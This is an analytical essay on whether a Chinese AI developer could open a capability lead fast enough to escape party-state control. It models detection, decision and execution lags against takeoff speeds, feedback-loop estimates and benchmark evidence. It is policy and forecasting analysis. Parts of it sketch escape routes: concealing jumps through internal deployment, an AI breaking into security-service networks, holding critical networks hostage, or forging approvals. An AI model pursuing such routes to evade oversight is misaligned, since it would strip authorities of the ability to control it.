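# Whether a decisive AI lead would emerge faster than China's party-state could react

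## The question as a comparison of two durations

China's party-state consists of the Chinese Communist Party and the ministries, regulators, courts and security forces it directs. It can use law, shareholdings, appointments, licences, money and, in the last resort, force to make any technology company on its territory comply. This leverage depends on the company being the weaker side. An AI company might stop being weaker if its systems improved far enough. If that happened before officials noticed and acted, the company would no longer have to obey the law or the police.

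Whether leverage would fail in this way depends on two durations, both measured from the start of a jump in capability. The first is how long a company needs to reach the point where coercion no longer works. The second is how long the party-state needs to notice the jump, decide what to do and take control.

### The bodies that would have to act

Final authority lies with general secretary Xi Jinping and the Politburo with its Standing Committee, who make up the top Party leadership. Several bodies below them share AI policy, and their relative weight has shifted. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the shifts from 2017, when the Ministry of Science and Technology led a national plan that combined heavy investment with very little regulation. From 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), originally a regulator of internet content, became the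 dominant body. It wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and developers file their generative AI services with it (238 in 2024, up from 64 in 2023). The CAC is also a Party organ. PAI, a website that tracks AI regulators, lists it as the office of a Party commission that reports to the Central Committee.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, gained influence after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 showed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind. It signed the 2023 rules on generative AI second, after the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and Chinese officials judge rank partly by the order of signatures. Because the NDRC is responsible for growth, it would presumably consider the economic damage before agreeing to cripple a successful company.

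The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, which gives it a say over whether AI technology may leave the country. Two security services also matter, the Ministry of State Security (intelligence and counter-intelligence) and the Ministry of Public Security (the police), since a forcible takeover would need their officers. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for China to swiftly establish a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His call suggests that no such system was working yet.

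The officials who handle AI in public are mostly not the ones who would seize a company. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the foreign ministry led the Chinese side at the 2024 talks with the United States, joined by the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC, the industry ministry and the Party's foreign affairs commission. His list includes neither the commerce ministry nor a security service. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine Chinese bodies or networks with a stake in assessing how dangerous a company's best model is, including the army, and concludes that Beijing still lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI risk. The CAC audits models, but Singer and Sheehan report that its audits concentrate on how a model answers politically sensitive questions, so a model that is extremely good at AI research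 could pass them all.

### The developers and their distance from the frontier

AI capability in China is spread across many companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai as the internationally known developers, and lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan and MiniMax as others with their own families of models. Some developers had unlikely origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined the field in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) puts the total at 5,100 AI firms and describes more than thirty provincial governments funding rival companies, often at odds with Beijing's priorities. Officials who watched only the best-known developers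 could therefore miss a lead emerging elsewhere.

The best Chinese models trail the US frontier, which in late 2026 means Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by some months, though estimates vary. Most comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the strongest of these are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a common index and found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

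Tests that developers cannot prepare for tend to show a wider gap. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, it appeared about two months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a lag of eight to ten months when the test questions were private and four to six months when they were public.

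Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, had a similar reception in July 2026. US AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 then finished above Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until a month earlier, in a widely watched text ranking. A week after the release, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17, on average, of a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, while the best US models reached 28.5.

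These figures compare companies with each other, so they do not measure how close any company is to escaping its own government's control. They are relevant to how easily that government could tell. Two ways of testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, a published model, gave results six months apart, and an official judging an unpublished model would have less evidence. Internal deployment, a firm's use of a model in its own work before or without releasing it, produces no public score. Raschka gives the same caution about US labs, which may have reached their scores earlier with private models.

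Trailing the United States may even help Beijing a little. If Chinese companies tend to reproduce American capabilities some months later, American releases give Chinese officials advance notice. Officials would lose that notice if a Chinese company took the lead, or if an American company made a jump in capability but kept it internal.

### What makes a lead decisive

For the purposes of leverage, an AI lead is decisive when the party-state can no longer force the firm that holds it to comply. A firm could have a better model than Alibaba, OpenAI or anyone else and still hand it over when the police arrive, because the state can enter its data centers, cut their power, and reach its engineers in Hangzhou or Beijing. The lead could become decisive if the firm's AI broke into the security services' networks and stayed ahead of them, or if so much of the economy ran on it that switching it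 off would hurt the state more than the firm.

Nobody has measured where this threshold lies, and it would shift over time. The party-state can draw on the models of every other Chinese developer, so a firm three months ahead of a dozen domestic rivals faces a government with access to AI nearly as good as its own. The spread of capability that Gul describes therefore helps Beijing, at least while the gaps stay small.

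The better-known term "decisive strategic advantage" sets a much higher bar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* (2014) for an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who expect someone to gain such an advantage. They argue that once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, progress will no longer depend on the speed of human researchers. The developer with the best AI will then improve fastest, widen its lead, and be able to turn that lead into weapons and defences that no rival can match. The paper quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought that a lead of only months could be decisive if the acceleration were rapid enough.

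A firm could hold a decisive lead over its own state without being close to world domination. It would only need to become impossible for that state to coerce, even if the United States, its military and its AI companies remained as strong as before. A Chinese developer that was second or third in the world could in principle do this, because its lead would be over the Chinese authorities and whatever AI they command.

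A firm that dominated the world would also dominate its own government. But a firm might build a system powerful enough to give world dominance to whoever directed it, and still be vulnerable to a police raid on the day the system was ready. If that raid succeeded, the party-state would gain the advantage instead. So a forecast that some Chinese company will build overwhelmingly powerful AI doesn't settle who would control it.

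### The timing test

The window is the time from the start of a capability jump inside a firm to the point where coercion would no longer work. Call it W. Reaction time runs from the same start to effective state control, and it has three parts:

- Detection lag (D) lasts until someone who can set the central authorities in motion knows about the jump. A county official who has heard a rumour does not end it.
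- Decision lag (C) lasts from then until a body that the others will obey gives an order.
- Execution lag (E) lasts from the order until the state actually controls the model, the computers and the people needed to run them. An announcement or a fine does not end it.

Leverage fails through timing when

D + C + E > W.

The figures in the table are illustrative and estimate nothing. They show how the inequality behaves.

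| Illustrative case | Detection | Decision | Execution | Reaction time | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump noticed at mid-year | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month | 8 months | 12 months | In time, with 4 months to spare |
| Jump hidden for most of the year | 11 months | 1 month | 1 month | 13 months | 12 months | Too late by 1 month |
| Same speed of action, much faster jump | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month | 4 months | 3 months | Too late by 1 month |

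In the first two rows, the authorities decide and act equally fast, and only the secrecy differs. If deciding and acting takes two months, a 12-month window leaves them ten months to find out, and a three-month window leaves them one. Whether a government wins therefore depends on its speed relative to the jump, and being quick by ordinary standards may not be enough.

Nobody knows these four quantities in advance, so the question is how likely their sum is to exceed the window. If long detection lags tend to coincide with short windows, that probability is higher than separate guesses about each quantity would suggest. A software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms that make AI better without needing more chips, could cause both. It could shorten the window, though models of takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level at research to far beyond it) give different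 estimates of how much. It would also remove one of the clearest outward signs of a jump, a large purchase of hardware, which could delay detection.

Detection looks like the hardest part of the reaction time to shorten from outside the AI companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study by the policy research organisation RAND written mainly for American readers, examines how governments might see such a jump coming. It identifies the degree to which AI is speeding up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator. The companies are best placed to track this, and outsiders relying on indirect signals would get far less reliable answers. The study adds that yearly assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. Chinese authorities have means of access to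 companies that American authorities lack, so they may not face the same difficulty to the full extent. Still, Singer and Sheehan write that China's leaders seemed surprised by DeepSeek's success in early 2025.

The two durations also affect each other. Officials who suspect something can cut a data centre's electricity long before they understand what is inside it, which gives them more time to react. A company that suspects an investigation can speed up its work or hide more of it.

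Leverage could also fail without any delay. Coercing the founder might not give officials the capability, the team might already have moved abroad with the model, or an ally high in the Party might protect the firm from officials who knew everything. The claim that leverage would fail "mainly through timing" can therefore turn out to be false. One can check a particular scenario by supposing that the authorities had known on the first day and acted on the second. Delay was the cause if they would then have kept control; otherwise, the cause was something else.

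### Control before a lead and control after it

Reactive seizure means taking control of a firm, its staff or its assets after someone has noticed a lead. For it to work, the lags for detection, decision and execution must together be shorter than the window. Past crackdowns on technology companies give some idea of how long these lags last. Preemptive control means arrangements that exist before any lead appears, such as approval rules, Party committees, officials stationed in companies and golden shares (small state shareholdings with special rights such as a board seat or a veto). An official inside the company might shorten detection, and a veto in the articles of association might shorten decision and execution.

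Some measures are partly reactive and partly preemptive. Singer and Sheehan recount that after DeepSeek's breakthrough, authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and some employees reportedly surrendered their passports. Those steps came after one success but before any decisive lead, at a company that by then had worldwide attention. To preempt the next surprise, which came from a food-delivery company, the party-state would have needed similar controls there.

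## Theoretical models of how fast a lead could open

A government that relies on seizing a company has to act before the company's lead becomes decisive, so it needs to know how much time it might have. Nobody has observed such a lead, and the nearest substitutes are models of takeoff, which economists, philosophers and AI researchers have built to estimate how quickly AI might improve once it does its own research. Most of these models were built with American laboratories or the whole world in mind, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to a Chinese company and its government.

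### Clock time and economic time

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes "minutes, hours, or days" (quoted in Luuk, 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*). A moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries.

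Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different measure in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, based on growth in world output. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, it doubles within a single year without first doubling over four years. Even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year.

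The two measures tend to agree if companies sell each improvement as they make it, but they diverge when a company keeps its improvements in the laboratory. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in 18 months and uses its systems only to build their successors. This is a complete moderate takeoff by Bostrom's measure, but Christiano's cannot yet classify it because world output has barely changed. If the company then released everything and world output doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's measure, and an official who followed economic statistics would have had no warning.

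This could happen even without deliberate secrecy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Because AI needs only the narrow kind to speed up its own development, AI research could accelerate for some time while the rest of the economy changed little.

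The state's window to react should be measured in calendar time, because that is what limits police and regulators. The length of a takeoff is only a rough guide to that window, because a company might become impossible to coerce well before its AI was superintelligent, or might stay within reach of the police for some time afterwards.

### The software feedback loop

Most arguments for a short window depend on the software feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this loop in two steps. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they add to the effective research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which add to it further.

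Whether the loop speeds up or runs down depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The economist Charles Jones published an equation for this in 1995, to describe technological progress in general, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers have adapted it to AI. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a given set of chips can do. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much. The growth rate of A is

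g = k·L^λ·A^(−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a company must quadruple its researchers to double the pace. The exponent β (beta) reflects how new ideas become harder to find as A rises, so the same researchers raise A more slowly when it is already high.

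While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI does all of it. The amount of AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by the work each chip can do, so with a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L, and folding the number of chips into a new constant k′, gives

g = k′·A^λ·A^(−β) = k′·A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the software still improves, but more and more slowly. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and growth accelerates when r exceeds 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 in the same cases.)

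In steady growth, the ratio r is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort yields 1.2 doublings of software. Since the software now supplies the effort, each round produces more than enough research effort for the next.

A measures efficiency, so the equation describes a rapid increase in the quantity of AI labour but not in its intelligence. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

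One company can run this software loop inside its own data centres, which is why it matters so much for leverage. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare it with loops in which AI also improves chip technology or the whole chain of chip production. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and a full-stack explosion, which includes chip production, to spread it across many countries and industries. A Chinese company attempting a full-stack explosion would need factories, suppliers and permits, giving officials many more chances to notice.

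### Estimates of r and the forecasts built on them

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has published the best-known estimates. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the case for a software explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles, at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

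Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their range also ran from below 1 to above it. They think a software explosion is hard to rule out, but they have little confidence in the estimates because the available measures of research effort and software progress are very imperfect.

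Estimates of r depend heavily on the choice of data. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1. But they also list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for training small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. If research inputs still tripled, the low estimate would put r at about 0.4, which implies a loop that runs down, and the high estimate would put it at about 2.1, which implies a loop that accelerates sharply.

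These estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is today, while people still do much of the work. Gaining one point on Epoch AI's capability index takes roughly 15% more software efficiency, so with r near 1, each point must raise research productivity by about 15% for the next to come as quickly. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it would need to accelerate without more chips or staff.

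That percentage has been rising. The same paper quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A loop that is too weak today could pass the threshold within a few model generations.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a more detailed simulation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, covers the period from today's systems through the full automation of coding to superintelligence. It puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point.

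The predicted date of full coding automation depends heavily on uncertain assumptions. According to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, changing one of the simulation's 33 parameters could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The paper offers a model with eight parameters instead. Both models are mainly useful here for estimating when a takeoff might start. A later start would give Chinese authorities more years to prepare, but no more time to react once the takeoff began.

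In 2026 the AI Futures Project published a worked example of a takeoff that lasts 18 months, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model around this example. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research using the same amount of computing power is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. On those assumptions, the company in the model takes 15 months to get halfway up a scale of capability and three months to cover the rest.

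The 18-month takeoff is a judgment that Gan adopts for illustration, and Gan also runs the model with takeoffs of nine to 36 months. Forecasters have no past takeoffs to check their predictions against. Sarma and colleagues list takeoff speed among forecasters' main disagreements and describe the field's methods as immature.

### How a three-month lead grows

The end of an accelerating takeoff matters a great deal because progress is fastest then. Suppose a company's software takes four months to double in efficiency for the first time, and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The second takes 3.2 months, the third about 2.6, and the tenth about half a month. All ten take just under 18 months, and by then the software is 1,024 times as efficient as at the start.

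A rival follows the same path three months later. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, the rival has completed about six, so its software is about 15 times weaker. If every doubling had taken four months, the rival's software would be only about 1.7 times weaker throughout.

The next table compares four speeds. It holds β at 0.5 and varies λ, with a first doubling of four months in every case.

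| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Leader's advantage over a rival 3 months behind, after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.80 times | 18 months | 15 times |
| 1.2 | 0.93 times | 30 months | 2.6 times |
| 1.0 | The same | 40 months | 1.7 times |
| 0.8 | 1.07 times | 56 months | 1.3 times |

The example with a 15-fold lead needs a value of r well above Forethought's central estimate. At r = 1.2, progress accelerates, but a three-month lead grows only from 1.7-fold to 2.6-fold over two and a half years. A lead widens only if r exceeds 1, and whether the state has time to respond depends on how far above 1 it is.

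Even in the fastest case, most of the lead opens late. The leader is 1.8 times ahead after six months, 2.7 times after 12 and 4.3 times after 15. The lead then more than triples in under three months. An official who waited until one company was four times ahead of its competitors would have little more than three months before the lead reached 15 times.

Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of AI that improves itself, because it would bring the contest closer to winner-take-all for a rival a few months behind. He also shows that the acceleration cannot continue indefinitely. If the doubling times in the example kept shrinking by the same proportion, the company would complete infinitely many doublings within 20 months. But each round of improvement takes some minimum time, because the next system has to be designed, trained and tested. As long as that minimum stays above zero, capability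 can still rise extremely fast, but it cannot become infinite by a fixed date.

A practical minimum doubling time could also limit the lead. If no doubling could take less than a month, a stricter assumption than Ord's, ten doublings would take about 19 months. The rival would then finish three doublings behind, or eight times weaker instead of 15 times.

With an eightfold or 15-fold software advantage, the leader gets eight or 15 times as much AI work from each chip. Chinese authorities could offset some of this by giving the runner-up more chips. Against a 15-fold advantage, a rival with 15 times as many chips would have the same quantity of AI labour as the leader. If the leader's systems had also become more intelligent, extra copies of a weaker model might not make up the difference, just as 15 average chess players working together would not match a grandmaster.

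The example also leaves out copying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that followers can catch up by distilling the leader's model, which means training their own on its answers, or by stealing it. They report that observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that keeping out the best-resourced governments would require level five. A company on Chinese territory would be an even easier target for China's security services. However, distillation requires access to the leader's model, which outsiders lack if it is deployed only internally, and a thief has to know that there is something worth stealing.

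### Limits from chips and experiments

Critics of the software loop doubt that software can improve so quickly on a fixed stock of chips, because researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training a model. A company with a million brilliant AI researchers but no spare chips would have to delay many of their experiments. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

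The equation can account for limited computing. Suppose research depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments, and the computing is fixed. Doubling the AI workforce then raises total research effort by only about 41%, and r has to exceed 2 before growth accelerates. Forethought's central value of 1.2 would fall well short. If experiments were even harder to replace with thinking, the extra researchers would soon add almost nothing.

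A reasonable reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a more efficient algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a test model, the same chips can run twice as many tests, and the threshold for r falls back towards 1. This reply holds as long as small experiments are informative about large models. If researchers have to test each idea near the full size of the latest system, experiments need more computing power as the systems grow. Cunningham and colleagues describe attempts to measure how far labour can replace experimental computing as inconclusive, so the objection remains open.

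Computing is a tighter constraint in China, where US export controls have left developers short of advanced chips. Gan's model was made for frontier labs in general, but it gives a rough idea of the effect. In it, the pace of research rises with the square root of computing, so a company needs four times the chips to go twice as fast. Starting with a quarter of the computing would stretch the 18-month takeoff to about 27 months, and starting with a tenth would stretch it to about 33.

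Both figures assume that the company's computing still doubles every six months. If it started with a tenth of the computing and could buy no more chips, the same formula gives about 100 months. A chip shortage that only puts Chinese companies behind therefore delays them by about a year, while one that stops their computing from growing could delay them by almost seven.

Scarce chips give the party-state more time to react, and officials who control the supply can choose which companies get them. But a shortage also gives developers a strong reason to look for less visible improvements in software.

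Progress might also come in bursts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model development than others. Suppose two necessary steps each account for half the compute used to develop a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step eventually needed no compute, the total would fall by half and then stop falling. To the company, the first months might look like the start of an intelligence explosion. Officials who missed the start of a burst could still catch up after it stalled, unless the company had already used its temporary lead to protect itself.

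In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade. They expect the largest speed-ups in fields like mathematics and computer science, where researchers can reason or simulate their way to results, and smaller ones in fields like drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

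Luuk extends this with a simulation in which agents search for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents are better at choosing which hypothesis to test, but each test takes a fixed amount of time. Intelligence helps most where most ideas are wrong, because a less intelligent agent wastes many tests. The largest speedups came in the scenario with slow physical tests, where a superintelligent agent finished 8.9 times as fast as an ordinary one.

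Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time in the physical scenario, compared with 9.4 in the digital one, where each test took a hundredth as long. So a large advantage from intelligence need not mean rapid progress. This result is partly due to Luuk's simulation design, which did not let agents invent quicker tests. Real scientists sometimes do, and a superintelligent system presumably would too.

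Luuk accepts that purely digital work is an exception. Hacking and most AI research are digital, so slow laboratory experiments would do little to stop a software lead from opening. They would matter more once a company tried to turn its software into weapons, factories or an independent power supply.

### From capability to power

None of the equations above includes the time a company would need to escape its government's reach. To do so, the company would need a way to counter arrests, frozen accounts and power cuts.

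Luuk separates intelligence from knowledge and control, which is a useful way to think about the missing step. Control means the actions a system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. A very intelligent system on an isolated server might know how to disable a city's police network but have no way of reaching it, while a much less intelligent system that already ran the network could do great damage.

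How long it would take to gain control would depend on the route. If the company's AI already ran banking, logistics or government systems, it might have enough control as soon as it was able to use it. If it first had to break into the security services' networks, a sufficiently skilled system might need days or weeks. Building weapons or a private power station would take far longer, and the company would have to order materials and occupy land, which many officials could notice.

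Approvals would slow some of these routes further. In Luuk's digital scenario, adding steps that required authorisation cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligent agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for permission took up a larger share of its total time. A Chinese company that needed a licence, a bank transfer or a grid connection would face similar delays, unless its AI could forge the approval or do without it.

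Being able to improve algorithms might not give a company any of the abilities it would need for a campaign against a government. Under the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the company could have a system that was outstanding at AI research but mediocre at planning such a campaign. Some narrow skills would be more useful than others, though. A system that was very good at coding would probably also be good at finding security flaws.

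According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe draw on earlier general-purpose technologies to argue that states are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Their reason is that military strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. A company would be in an even weaker position because it has no army, while the party-state has the world's largest by active personnel.

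This argument is strong against a company that tried to defeat the Chinese state in open conflict, but weaker against one that only wanted to be left alone. Holding critical networks hostage could be quick. Making the economy depend on the company's AI would take longer, since thousands of organisations would have to adopt it, and officials would see that happening.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how large a lead would have to be. A system at capability level 30, for example, might dominate opponents at level 15 but not those at level 29. To have a decisive lead over the Chinese authorities, the company would then have to stay well ahead of every model they could obtain from its competitors. The worked example shows how that might happen in the last few months of a fast takeoff, but it looks much less likely if r is 1.2.

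How long officials have to react depends on both stages. Suppose capability takes 18 months to reach the necessary level, and officials learn of the jump after 15. If the company could then secure itself in two weeks by digital means, the window would last 18.5 months, leaving officials three and a half months to decide and act. If it needed a year to build physical defences, the window would last 30 months, leaving them 15. The company could shorten the total by starting its preparations early, but that would increase the risk of discovery.

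### The range of windows

The table below shows how long the capability stage might last under different assumptions. Gaining control would take additional time, except where the company could prepare for it during that stage.

| Capability stage | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|
| Minutes to weeks | AI can improve itself without long training runs or slow experiments |
| 9 to 36 months, with 18 as the main case | Full automation of coding starts a takeoff, and computing keeps growing; the range comes from Gan's variants |
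| About 18 months for ten doublings | AI does all the research, chips do not hold it back, and r is about 1.6 |
| About 30 months for ten doublings | The same, with r at 1.2 |
| About 33 months | Gan's main case for a company that starts with a tenth of the computing |
| About 100 months | The same company cannot add any chips |
| No widening lead from software alone | r is 1 or lower, or experiments hold the loop back |

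In the shortest case, a seizure made in reaction to the lead would have almost no chance of working, because even a government that acted within a month would be too late. This case also requires the most demanding assumption. Today's developers spend most of their research computing on experiments, and a company that had to train each new system would struggle to fit many generations into a few days.

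A capability stage of a year or more fits the evidence better. Estimates of r centre close to 1, the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and Chinese developers have fewer chips than the companies these models mostly describe. But even a long stage could leave a government little time to react. In Gan's main case, the first half of the rise in capability takes 15 months and the second half takes three, so a government that noticed the takeoff only after 15 months would have three months to deal with the second half.

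## What current systems show about the size and visibility of jumps

Measurements of today's AI show how fast capability is rising, how far apart the developers are and how much of this an outsider can see, but they can't establish how long a takeoff would last. Public models have improved quickly, and several developers have stayed close to one another in capability. The best evidence of acceleration comes from unreleased models at Anthropic, and outside researchers found it only because the company gave them access.

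### The speed of public progress

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. It times skilled professionals on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The agent usually finishes much sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the people it times are new to each task, so they probably take longer than someone who does similar work every day.

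Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits a trend to METR's data in which the horizon doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. Single releases can run well ahead of this trend. The horizon rose fivefold in six months, from about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The trend would have given a little more than a doubling over that period.

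A steep rise on a chart of AI time horizons may reflect only a modest improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 with a slight improvement, while the next tenfold rise, from 30 minutes to five hours, takes a much larger one.

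METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 5.5 months, that is more than six months of progress, so a regulator who planned to step in when a model reached a horizon of, say, 40 hours could be half a year early or late. The error would matter less for comparing two companies, because it would affect both in much the same way.

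The top of the scale is a bigger problem for anyone watching for a decisive lead. In May 2026, along with an early result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Two models could both score above 16 hours even if one was far more capable than the other. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

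Scores on other tests can rise suddenly and then stop being informative. ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must work out unfamiliar games without instructions, appeared in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported at the time that people could solve every game and that the best AI models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

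An official following this test would have seen a very large jump in eight months but no clear lead, because two companies had made the jump by the same month. Changing the setup moved OpenAI's score by 30 points, more than three times the gap between the companies. One model has now scored 100%, so the test can't measure how much better the next one is.

### Progress inside the laboratories

Benchmarks tend to overstate what AI can do in a working laboratory. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour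 research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running trained models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation for 1 September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the real horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. OpenAI's agents can do nearly half of the tasks that take a person several hours, but they reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take minutes.

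This unreliability is a good reason to doubt that present systems are about to produce a runaway lead, because people have to check so much of the work. It also makes possible a jump that few outsiders would notice. If a company made its agents much more dependable, they could take over long projects that now need constant supervision, even if they were no better at the hardest problems. Naam's comparison also provides little evidence about Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of data than OpenAI.

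AI now writes most of the code at the leading US laboratories, but this share is a poor guide to who is ahead, partly because it cannot exceed 100%. If AI goes from writing 90% of a company's code to writing 99%, the part left to people shrinks by nine-tenths, while AI's share rises by only nine percentage points. The volume of code has no such limit, and Anthropic reports that Mythos raised the amount its staff merged into its codebase eightfold. But METR (2026) considers code production difficult to translate into research productivity. OpenAI likewise expects research as a whole to speed up less than its coding figures suggest, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

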